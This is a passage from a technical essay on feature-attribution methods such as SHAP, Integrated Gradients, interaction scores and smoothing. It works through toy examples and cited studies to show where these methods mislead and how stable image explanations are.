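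Fokkema and colleagues also tested an automatic check of profile pictures. The check squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. For one rejected picture, the slopes, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background enough would have made the picture pass. The squared difference was at its minimum, where its slope is zero, like x² at x = 0.

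*Counterfactual explanations*, which show a nearby input with the desired decision, do provide recourse, but they can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the shortest way out is to the left for a point just left of the centre and to the right for a point just right of it. Fokkema and colleagues would sooner give up continuity than recourse. They also suggest listing several directions instead of one, or using models for which the accepted inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. The nearest accepted input is then unique and changes continuously with the original input.

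Their theorem concerns places where the correct direction switches, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies at every input. Neither helps with people who cannot change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that in a credit dataset of 5,842 people, between 22% and 53% of those refused had no recourse under any explanation, depending on the model. Another 25% to 41% could reverse the refusal by changing a single feature, and the rest had to change at least two.

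### A share was never meant to be a slope

Defenders of contributions can accept all of this and reply that a share of a past difference isn't meant to predict the effect of a change. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, follow other geoscientists in separating "sensitivity" methods such as slopes from "attribution" methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). With a baseline of zero, each feature contributes +1, which correctly divides the output of 2. But if (1, 1) is read as a direction and both features are raised by the same amount, the output doesn't change. Hui and colleagues accept that the scores are right as shares, but conclude that they are of no use to a scientist who wants to influence the outcome.

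Sarpong and Commey say the usual SHAP values show how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to its baseline value. This works for x(2 − x), since resetting x from 1.5 to 0 removes its contribution of 0.75. With several features, it holds in general only if they don't interact, and it failed for the left and right shoes.

The reference population also matters. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. The slope for x₂ is −8, so this person should lower x₂ to get a higher score. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, its Shapley value is −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. The sign changes with the population, as it did with the baseline for the loan applicant, so this person can't rely on the sign as advice.

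This reply defends the definition of a contribution but not the way people use contributions. If a zero score is only a share, the cancer researchers had no basis for concluding from it that an eligibility rule made no difference.

### Simpler models and fuller explanations

Another reply is that the theorem allows too many models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau read it as a result about overly general assumptions. Limiting the curvature, as their bound does, rules out the sharp bends the proof relies on, but the user still has to divide each contribution by the distance from the baseline to get a slope.

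Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, show that slopes depend on such restrictions too. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. Slopes are not informative among all differentiable models, because one can give a model any slope at the input by changing it only in a tiny region around that input, leaving its outputs at a sample of other points unchanged. Slopes become informative if the models have small slopes and little curvature. SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general.

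This definition is demanding. In any differentiable model, a nonzero slope still gives the right direction for a small enough step, even where Günther and colleagues class it as uninformative. But the user doesn't know how small the step has to be. Günther and colleagues suggest that the provider of an explanation could supply this information, either by disclosing limits on the model's complexity or by guaranteeing that the explanation holds throughout a region.

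In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to SHAP. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old one. The doctor might conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. But for one patient in their data, the prediction fell when they raised the patient's age and changed nothing else, even though the SHAP values for age rose with age among the 50 most similar patients.

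This can happen because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. Chest pain during exercise, for instance, might count as a risk only at certain ages. The doctor's reading is safe if the model is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions that each use one feature. The SHAP value for age then depends only on age, and the difference between its values at two ages is exactly the change in the prediction. A model can also be nearly additive among similar patients without being additive everywhere.

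The proposed card lets the doctor check this. The provider takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each patient's age directly and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as an envelope around the SHAP values. If the envelope is narrow, the doctor can use the SHAP plot to estimate the effect of age for patients in that group. For the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the envelope was so wide that the plot did not reliably show the direction of the effect.

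## Features that act together: exclusive-or, products and correlated inputs

The doctor's reading of the age plot fails when there is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. If 0 stands for a switch that is down and 1 for a switch that is up, the light is on when exactly one switch is up. One formula for this rule, known as *exclusive-or*, is

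f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The light is off when both switches are up, as it is at the baseline, where both are down. Along the straight line between these inputs, the slope for x₁ falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a contribution of 0. The Shapley value is also 0, because it averages the effect of raising the switch first, which turns the light on (+1), and raising it second, which turns the light off (−1). Both methods also give x₂ a contribution of 0, even though flipping either switch would turn the light on.

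Every complete method that treats the two switches alike must give each a contribution of zero. The predictions at the input and the baseline are equal, so the contributions must add up to zero, and by symmetry they must be equal. These are correct shares of a difference of zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that either switch is irrelevant.

The slopes at (1, 1) do better. Both are −1, so they correctly predict that moving one switch down raises the output by 1. If both switches move down, the tangent plane predicts a rise of 2, but the light stays off. But a trained network may not have these slopes. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) examines a neural network that represents exclusive-or and is flat around all four combinations, so its slopes and second derivatives there don't show that the switches matter.

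Products cause a different problem. The area of a rectangle is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, which is 6 for a width of 2 and a height of 3. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the slope for the width rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Its average of 1.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the width a contribution of 3. The height also gets 3. The Shapley values are the same, because the whole area appears when the second side is added, and each side is second in half of the orderings. Gradient times input gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the width and 2 × 3 = 6 for the height. Each 6 is the area that would disappear if that side shrank to zero, but adding them to get 12 counts the same area twice. For a product of k features, the gradient-times-input total is k times the output.

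The shares of 3 and 3 add up correctly, but a different function can have the same shares. The linear model 1.5x₁ + x₂ has the same predictions at (2, 3) and at the baseline, and the same contributions. If the width drops to zero, the linear model's output falls to 3, while the area falls to 0. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example, x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where all three features average zero. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. The paper proposes giving x₂ and x₃ a single joint score.

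### Scores for pairs

Another remedy is to keep the individual scores and add one for each pair of features. With two features, the joint effect is

f(both present) − f(only x₁) − f(only x₂) + f(neither).

The joint effect is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the switches and 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 for the rectangle. It is zero whenever the two features' separate effects add up. With more features, it can depend on which other features are present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, therefore put the features in random order, compute the joint effect given the features that come before both members of the pair, and average over the orders. Each single feature gets the effect of adding it alone to the baseline. All the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

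Janizek and colleagues propose Integrated Hessians, a method based on derivatives. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, which divides the contribution of x₁ between x₁ and x₂. The table compares the results.

| Method | Exclusive-or at (1, 1): x₁, x₂, pair | Product at (2, 3): x₁, x₂, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −1, −1, no score | 6, 6, no score |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value | 0, 0, no score | 3, 3, no score |
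| Shapley-Taylor index | +1, +1, −2 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Integrated Hessians | +½, +½, −1 | 1½, 1½, 3 |

One can recover the output for every combination of present and absent features from the Shapley-Taylor scores. In the switch example, the scores show that either switch alone turns the light on and that both together leave it off. Integrated Hessians also captures this cancellation, but in the rectangle example it gives each side an individual score of 1½, although a width without a height has no area. Dhamdhere and colleagues rule this out with an axiom that keeps purely joint effects out of the scores for single features.

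Their pair scores have a similar weakness when three features act together. If a model returns 1 only when three features are all present, each pair gets ⅓, although no pair has any effect without the third feature. Scores for triples would correct this, but the number of scores grows quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

The number of model runs needed to compute an exact score for a pair grows exponentially with the number of features. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 inputs. With 500 features, they estimated that the Shapley interaction index, an older score for pairs, would take 1,000 hours, even when approximated from 200 samples. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods with few features but scaled better to many. It needs second derivatives, which are zero in piecewise linear networks,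 so one first has to replace the kinks in those networks with smooth curves.

Dhamdhere and colleagues save time by computing pair scores only for features that already have large contributions. This shortcut would fail on exclusive-or, where both features have contributions of zero, so their pair score would never be computed.

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid that selection by assuming that only a few interactions matter. One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which hides the double negative. SPEX runs the model on many copies of a text with different words masked. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, so that it can decode the few large interactions from the outputs without testing every candidate. Earlier methods stopped at about 20 features,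 but modern problems often have hundreds, as *ProxySPEX* (2025) notes. SPEX handles about 1,000. On long inputs, it predicted the outputs for randomly masked copies up to 20% better than single-feature methods did. At that length, its settings imply tens of thousands of model runs for one explanation. It would also miss effects spread over very many small interactions.

### Hand-built networks with known answers

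Interactions also make it harder to tell whether a score is wrong. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, so they knew exactly how each one worked, and calculated the scores an ideal method should give. Every method they tested had zero or near-zero error on a plain weighted sum.

The methods did worse on *conflicting features*, where one feature cancels the effect of another. For instance, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In another test, where the slopes jumped from one value to another, Lee and colleagues measured how much the scores could change when the input changed slightly. They ran both tests on the hand-built networks and on networks trained to do the same tasks. Lower numbers are better in every column.

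| Method | Error on conflicts, hand-built | Error on conflicts, trained | Sensitivity with jumping slopes, hand-built | Sensitivity with jumping slopes, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 1.9 | 96.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 0.179 | 0.253 | 2.0 | 55.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
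| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The gradient-based methods fail on the hand-built conflicts because the cancelling feature pushes a unit of the network into its flat region. The slope there is zero, so both features score zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over many units, which would explain why the same methods did better on those networks.

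Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values both estimate the same quantity, but on conflicts Kernel SHAP had by far the largest errors, while sampled Shapley values had small ones. With enough samples, the coefficients of Kernel SHAP's linear surrogate are exactly the Shapley values, however nonlinear the model is. Most of the gap must therefore be estimation error, which more samples would reduce. Lee and colleagues instead attribute Kernel SHAP's poor result to the linear surrogate's inability to fit a nonlinear model.

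The scores that the benchmark treats as correct also depend on a convention, the order in which features are removed. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the output, and a second cancels this but does nothing on its own. Lee and colleagues remove the cancelling feature first, which raises the output from 0 to 1, and then the other, which lowers it to 0 again. The cancelling feature therefore scores −1 and the other +1. In the opposite order, neither removal changes the output, so both features would score 0. The gradient-based methods also return 0 for both, which the benchmark counts as errors. It would also count the exact Shapley values, −½ and +½, as errors.

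In another test, a category such as "old" or "young" changes the weight of a continuous feature such as salary. Here Lee and colleagues use the opposite order and remove the continuous feature first, so the category gets no credit even though it changes the weight. On the hand-built version, Integrated Gradients had an error of zero and sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073. The benchmark is good at exposing software faults and methods that miss a conflict altogether, but where features interact, a method's small error partly reflects its agreement with the order of removal that Lee and colleagues chose.

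### Blame for a feature unrelated to the target

Correlated inputs can make scores misleading even in a linear model, where features don't interact. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the suppressor features that Haufe and colleagues warn about. In their simplest case, the target z is either 1 or −1, and the model has two inputs:

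x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = the same noise.

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise, although x₂ alone gives no information about z.

If z is 1 and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the prediction is 1. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are +3 and −2. A user could easily take the −2 as evidence that the target is −1, but x₂ is equally likely to be 2 whether the target is 1 or −1.

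Wilming and colleagues then allow each input its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best weight for x₂, divided by the weight for x₁, is

−c × s₁/s₂.

In one plotted setting, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which gives a ratio of about −1.01. The unrelated feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one's, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove it.

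They derived the scores that common methods give to x₂. When the noises are correlated, slopes, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give it a nonzero score, as does permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model gets when a feature's values are shuffled. Counterfactual explanations in this case change x₂ as well as x₁. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score is also nonzero unless x₂ equals its baseline.) *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* had already found the same tendency in experiments with 64 features.

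A few methods do give x₂ a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the simple case the output is z, which is unrelated to the noise, so x₂ gets zero. Two others, FIRM and M-plots, measure how the average output varies with a feature across the data. A version of the Shapley value that divides the model's explained variance also gives zero, but only if the model isn't retrained for each set of features. With retraining, x₂ gets a small negative score.

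Wilming and colleagues count a nonzero score for x₂ as a failure because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target. This requirement is reasonable for a scientist looking for signs of a disease. But −2 correctly describes the model, because the prediction would rise from 1 to 3 if x₂ dropped to zero while x₁ stayed at 3. A score of zero would hide the model's dependence on x₂, so no single score can both meet their requirement and describe the model correctly.

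Testing a method by deleting features doesn't resolve this either, because deleting x₂ makes the model less accurate, so such tests favour methods that give x₂ a large score. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a large score for a protected attribute, such as sex or race, may mean either that the model uses it as evidence about the target or that the model is removing its influence from the other features. An auditor has to know how the features are related in the data to tell which is happening.

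### How to fill in absent features

SHAP usually fills in absent features with values from a dataset. *Interventional* Shapley values draw these values without regard to the present features. *Conditional* Shapley values draw only values that occur together with those of the present features. The two agree when the features are independent. When features are correlated, according to Sarpong and Commey, the choice between the two is often the most consequential one in the method.

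The suppressor example shows how much it can matter. To keep the arithmetic simple, let z and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and take the same input, (3, 2). The interventional values are +3 and −2, as before. For the conditional values we need the average prediction given each feature alone. Given x₂ = 2 it is 0, because the noise carries no information about z. Given x₁ = 3 it is 1.5, because on average half of x₁ is signal. The conditional values are then

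x₁: ½ × (1.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1.25,

x₂: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

The score of the unrelated feature is much smaller, but it isn't zero.

Conditional values can also assign blame to a feature that the model doesn't use. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the model returns x₁, and x₂ is a second yes-or-no feature that equals x₁ with probability p. Suppose both are 1, p is 0.9, and x₁ is 1 half the time. The average prediction is 0.5, so the two features' values must add up to the remaining 0.5. Knowing only that x₂ is 1 raises the expected prediction to 0.9, so x₂ gets a conditional value of 0.2 and x₁ gets 0.3. The interventional value of x₂ is zero.

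Whether the 0.2 is a mistake depends on what the score is for. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports that some researchers welcome such scores because they can expose proxies. In redlining, for instance, a lender discriminates by neighbourhood without using race directly. A conditional score for race could reveal this even if race doesn't affect the model's prediction. But the score would not show that changing only the recorded race leaves the prediction unchanged.

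Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for explaining a model's decision to the person affected, and conditional values for discovering relationships in nature. In an experiment with gene activity data, conditional values found more of the truly relevant features when the model used only a few of the correlated ones. Interventional values improved when the researchers trained a model that spread its weights over correlated features. Either the model or the explanation can therefore spread credit over correlated features, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which did.

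Computing conditional values requires estimating how every set of features depends on the others, and errors in that estimate change the scores. Interventional values require no such estimate, but the model has to process combinations that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these artificial inputs for two correlated features, and some of them lie well outside the training data. The model's outputs for those inputs affect the scores, although nobody trained or tested the model on such inputs.

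### Models that differ only off the data

Training data can leave these outputs undetermined. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and average zero, and the baseline is also zero. The three models in the table then agree on every input in the data. The table shows scores for the input (2, 2).

| Model | Prediction | Slopes | Interventional Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
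| x₂ | 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 6x₂ − 5x₁ | 2 | −5, 6 | −10, 12 | 1, 1 |

No amount of such data can determine which model is right, yet x₁ gets no credit, all the credit or heavy blame depending on the model. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the interventional Shapley values. Each score is correct for its model, and the tangent planes are exact, but they describe what would happen if x₁ changed and x₂ did not, which never happens in the data.

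*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests this with forecasting models. Each value in a time series often depends closely on the one before, so nearly redundant inputs are common. The study compares a model that uses only the later of two values with a second model that adds a term equal to zero on all real data. For the earlier value, the average size of the slope was 0 in the first model and 0.25 in the second. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP both gave 0 and 0.20.

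The study concludes that models which agree on all real data should get identical explanations. It also requires a score of zero for any feature that adds no information about the prediction once the other features are known. This second requirement is too strict when two features, x₁ and x₂, determine each other. Each is redundant once the other is known, so both would get zero and nothing would account for the prediction.

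Methods that fill in missing values realistically had the opposite weakness in the same experiments. Two such methods, FIT and WinIT, replace a removed value with one generated from the rest of the series. They correctly gave the earlier value a score of zero in both models that agree on the data. But they also gave it zero in a third model, where it had an effect of its own. Dynamask, a related method, gave it only 0.01 in that model.

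For the three models in the table, the data determine the effect of moving both features together. In every model the two slopes add up to 1, so raising x₁ and x₂ by 1 each raises the output by 1, and the two features' contributions add up to 2. A joint score for the two features is therefore the same whichever model the training produced, but any division between them depends on the model's behaviour away from the data or on a rule for sharing credit.

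## Image explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

Two models can agree on all the data and still have different slopes. A single model can do something similar, with nearly equal outputs at two neighbouring inputs but very different slopes. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the output is always within 0.01 of x, and a graph of the function looks like a straight line. But the slope is

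1 + 10 cos(1000x),

which swings between −9 and +11 and completes a cycle every 0.006 units.

| x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.008 | +6.6 |
| 1.001 | 1.010 | −2.9 |
| 1.002 | 1.004 | −8.9 |
| 1.003 | 0.996 | −5.7 |

All four slopes are correct, but they hold only for tiny changes in x. Raising x from 1.002 by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1, while the tangent falls by 0.9. With a baseline of 0, the contribution of x equals the output, so it stays close to 1 in every row.

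A ripple of height a and frequency k can add up to a × k to the slope and a × k² to the second derivative. Here the height is 0.01 and the frequency is 1,000, so the ripple can add up to 10 to the slope and 10,000 to the second derivative. Keeping the ripple low doesn't limit the slope, because the frequency can be as high as we like.

### Two experiments on photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such instability in image classifiers. They took 512 photographs that a trained network classified correctly from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and changed the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 of the usual 256 levels, too little for a viewer to notice. They computed explanations before and after the change using slopes, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network.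 They ignored the signs of the scores.

Even when every pixel became 8 levels brighter or darker at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. This measure exaggerates the change a viewer would see, since a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

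Changes chosen to disturb the explanation altered it much more. In a photograph of a truck, the focus of the map moved to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. The labels stayed the same throughout, and the network's confidence changed little. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed that one can even choose what the new explanation looks like, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). In each trial they picked two ImageNet photographs at random and slightly altered one until its explanation resembled the other's. For example, a picture of a dog got the explanation of a picture of a cat. They ran 100 trials for each of six methods: slopes, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and three methods with their own rules for passing scores back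 through the layers.

The network gave every altered picture the same classification as the original. The full set of class probabilities also barely changed, with a median change of about 0.001, so nobody could have detected the alteration from the network's output. Dombrowski and colleagues got similar results with three other networks and a second dataset.

These experiments show how someone can deliberately alter an explanation. The random changes that Ghorbani and colleagues made are more informative about everyday use, because camera noise and file compression also alter pixels without targeting the explanation.

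### Why the explanation can turn

For a small change d to the input, the list of slopes changes by approximately H·d, where H is the Hessian. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the large number of pixels makes this change large. They consider a model with a single unit, g(w·x), where w is the list of weights and g is a curve. Every slope then changes by the same fraction,

(w·d) × g″/g′.

If each pixel value changes by ε in the direction that has the most effect, w·d is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the n weights are equal and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is √n. This is 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph and 55 for the 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10, the second dataset tested. The explanations of these smaller images were also more stable.

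This argument explains why the changes can be large, but not why different pixels stand out. In the one-unit model, all slopes grow or shrink by the same factor, so a map of relative importance would stay the same. The map can change only if the model has several units with different weights.

The geometric argument of Dombrowski and colleagues does cover rearrangement. Consider all images for which the network gives exactly the same output. They form a surface, much as all points at the same altitude form a contour line on a hiking map. The steepest way up is always perpendicular to the contour, so for someone who walks along it, the steepest direction turns only as much as the contour bends. For images, the steepest direction is the gradient divided by its length, which is the explanation without its overall scale. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

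change in direction ≤ λ × D,

where D is the distance between the two images along the surface and λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that area. The change is the length of the difference between the two directions, so it is 2 for a complete reversal.

A two-feature version of the ripple shows the theorem at work:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂).

The output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 0.00314). The slopes are (1, 10) at the first point and (1, −10) at the second, so the direction almost reverses, changing by 1.99. The points are 0.003 apart in a straight line, but D is about 0.02 because the contour between them runs out along one side of a wave and back along the other. The curvature reaches 10,000 at the crest, so the theorem allows a change of about 200, a hundred times the largest possible change. The theorem therefore shows what makes an explanation vulnerable, but its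 limit can be far too loose to use as an estimate.

The theorem also requires the gradient to have some minimum length. The curvature of the surface equals the second derivative along it divided by the length of the gradient, so explanations change direction most easily where the gradient is small. This is a problem for confident predictions, which often lie in saturated regions, where the gradient is close to zero.

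### Flat pieces and creases

In a network built from ReLU units, the surface of equal output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The explanation is constant within each piece. At a crease, the slopes jump and the curvature is infinite, so the theorem does not limit how much the explanation can change there.

A few units can produce a great many pieces. The layer

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

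rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks instead of one, and every further copy doubles their number. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, divide the interval into 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. If we multiply the result by 0.01 and add x, the output stays within 0.01 of x, and the slope alternates between +11.24 and −9.24. This is practically the rippled line again, except that its second derivative is zero at almost every input. Anyone who judged the stability of its slopes from the Hessian would conclude that they never change.

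In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined how slopes vary in deep networks with random weights. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs for their simplest networks, which had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. With one hidden layer, the slopes followed a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

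They explain this by counting paths. A slope is a sum over all paths from the input to the output that pass only through active units. For a typical pair of inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. At every layer, then, only half of the paths open to one input are also open to the other. After L layers the correlation between the two slopes is

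1/2ᴸ,

or about 0.001 for ten layers. The decline is much slower in residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. With suitable scaling, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 even after 100 layers.

The evidence that depth causes the noisy explanations of trained image classifiers is weak. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training, to explain why deep networks are hard to train, and expected the noise to decrease during training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, studied trained networks and found that depth had little effect on how quickly the fine detail in slope maps tails off. The shape of the activation function mattered much more. Networks of the same design produced smoother maps when their activation function had a rounded corner instead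 of the sharp corner of a ReLU.

### A faulty explanation or an unstable network

The slopes are correct both before and after the alteration, so if the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity has changed. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that these experiments show the explanations to be wrong.

This defence is right about slopes, and it also works for some contributions. With 100 left shoes and 101 right shoes, Integrated Gradients credits the left shoes with all 100 pairs. With 101 left and 100 right, there are still 100 pairs, but the right shoes now limit the number, so they get all the credit. The Shapley value gives each side 50 in both cases. Neither method is malfunctioning, but a user who expects similar inputs to get similar blame will find only the Shapley value acceptable.

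An accurate slope can still be irrelevant to the user's question. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) treats realistic inputs as a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. By a theorem of geometry, a function on this surface can be extended to the whole space with any choice of slopes perpendicular to the surface. So, as with the models that differ only off the data, much of an accurate explanation can describe changes that no real photograph undergoes.

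Unstable slopes are a real finding about the network for a user who wants to know whether imperceptible changes can affect the output. But a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis is asking about larger changes, such as the absence of a lesion, so even accurate slopes can be a bad answer to that question.

### What smoothing buys and what it hides

Averaging the slopes over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, gives an answer for larger changes. For the rippled line and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the average slope is

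1 + 10 exp(−(1000s)²/2) × cos(1000x).

With s = 0.001, the slope still varies between about −5 and +7. With s = 0.005, it is 1 everywhere to four decimal places, which matches the output's rise of about 0.1 when x rises by 0.1.

The average is exact only with unlimited copies. Individual slopes of the rippled line have a standard deviation of about 7, so the average of 50 copies has a standard error of about 1. Since the true average is +1, about one in six such averages would be negative. Dombrowski and colleagues describe 10 to 50 copies as typical.

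Their own remedy needs only one copy. It replaces each ReLU by a smooth function called softplus,

(1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βz)),

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is never more than β/4, so a smaller β spreads the bend over a wider range. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the curvature λ is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights. For a network with one layer, they also show that the replacement gives the same slopes as averaging over a particular kind of noise. In their experiments, lowering β brought back the original explanation of an altered image. Explanations from the smoothed network were also harder to manipulate when the alteration targeted them directly.

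The bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved for SmoothGrad doesn't depend on the number of features. As long as the gradient has the same maximum length, the bound is the same for a large photograph as for a small one, which helps with the build-up over many pixels that Ghorbani and colleagues describe.

However, a smoothed slope is the slope of a different function, which for the rippled line is f(x) = x. Mehrpanah and colleagues define an *explanation gap* as the squared difference between the slopes of the original and the smoothed function, added up over the data. For the rippled line, the squared difference averages 50, although the two functions never differ by more than 0.01. Smoothing removes the information someone would need to check whether the network reacts to single pixels.

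The smoothed function is usually unavailable for image networks, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the change in a map's fine detail. For a ReLU network trained on ten classes of photographs, SmoothGrad lowered their measure of detail from 0.390 to 0.286. A network trained with softplus units measured 0.202 before SmoothGrad, which changed the value by only 0.005.

This estimate can miss large differences, because two maps with the same amount of detail can highlight different objects. Integrated Gradients has an estimated gap of only 0.007 in the ReLU network, even though it measures shares rather than slopes. The comparison between the two networks is more convincing. It suggests that training a smoother network can produce smoother maps that describe the network making the predictions.

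In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several ways to do this on the same ten classes. The last column shows the largest change they found in a slope map's direction when they changed the image slightly, minus a penalty if the output also changed. This score can reach about 2.

| Treatment of a 50-layer residual network | Accuracy | Sensitivity of slope maps |
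|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smooth units put in after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on large slopes during training | 84% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Smoothing the network after training made the explanations perfectly stable but left it with an accuracy of 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss by using the smoothed network only for explanations and the original for predictions. A large β also keeps the two networks similar. Even so, a stable map is of little use if the network it describes can't recognise the picture, so anyone who smooths a network for its explanations should also report the smoothed network's accuracy.

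The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With large steps, training cannot settle where the error rises steeply as the weights change, so it ends in flatter regions. Since a network multiplies its inputs by weights, a small change to the weights often acts like a small change to the input, so flatness with respect to the weights tends to come with flatness with respect to the input. The experiment supports this link, though the proof needs further assumptions about the training. The larger learning rate worked about as well as the penalty on slopes, and the penalty made training roughly four times slower.

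### Reporting curvature with the score

Another option is to leave the slopes as they are and report how unstable they are. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, replace the single score for each feature with four numbers, all computed over a dataset:

| Number | Definition | Rippled line | Straight line 6.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | average absolute slope | 6.4 | 6.4 |
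| Volatility | variance of the slope | 50 | 0 |
| Non-linearity | average absolute second derivative | about 6,400 | 0 |
| Interaction | average absolute mixed second derivatives, added over the other features | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns apply the definitions to the rippled line and to a straight line. Impact alone does not distinguish the two functions.

Najafi and colleagues tested the method mostly on invented loan data, where they knew the right answers. In one dataset, risk was high for both young and old applicants. The average size of the SHAP values for age was 4.5, which did not reveal this U-shape, but age had by far the highest non-linearity. In another, the length of an applicant's credit history mattered only when combined with the number of recent credit inquiries. Its average SHAP value was 7.6, slightly more than that of a feature with a simple linear effect, but its interaction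 score was about 13 times as high. When they removed the inquiries from the data and trained a new model, the average SHAP value for credit history length fell to 0.4.

They also used the four numbers to improve a linear model. On a dataset built to have no linear effects, the model explained 1% of the variance. It explained 70% after they used the scores to choose one squared feature and one product to add. This shows that the scores can be used to find curvature and interactions deliberately built into a dataset. It is weaker evidence about real data, where there may be no simple term to add.

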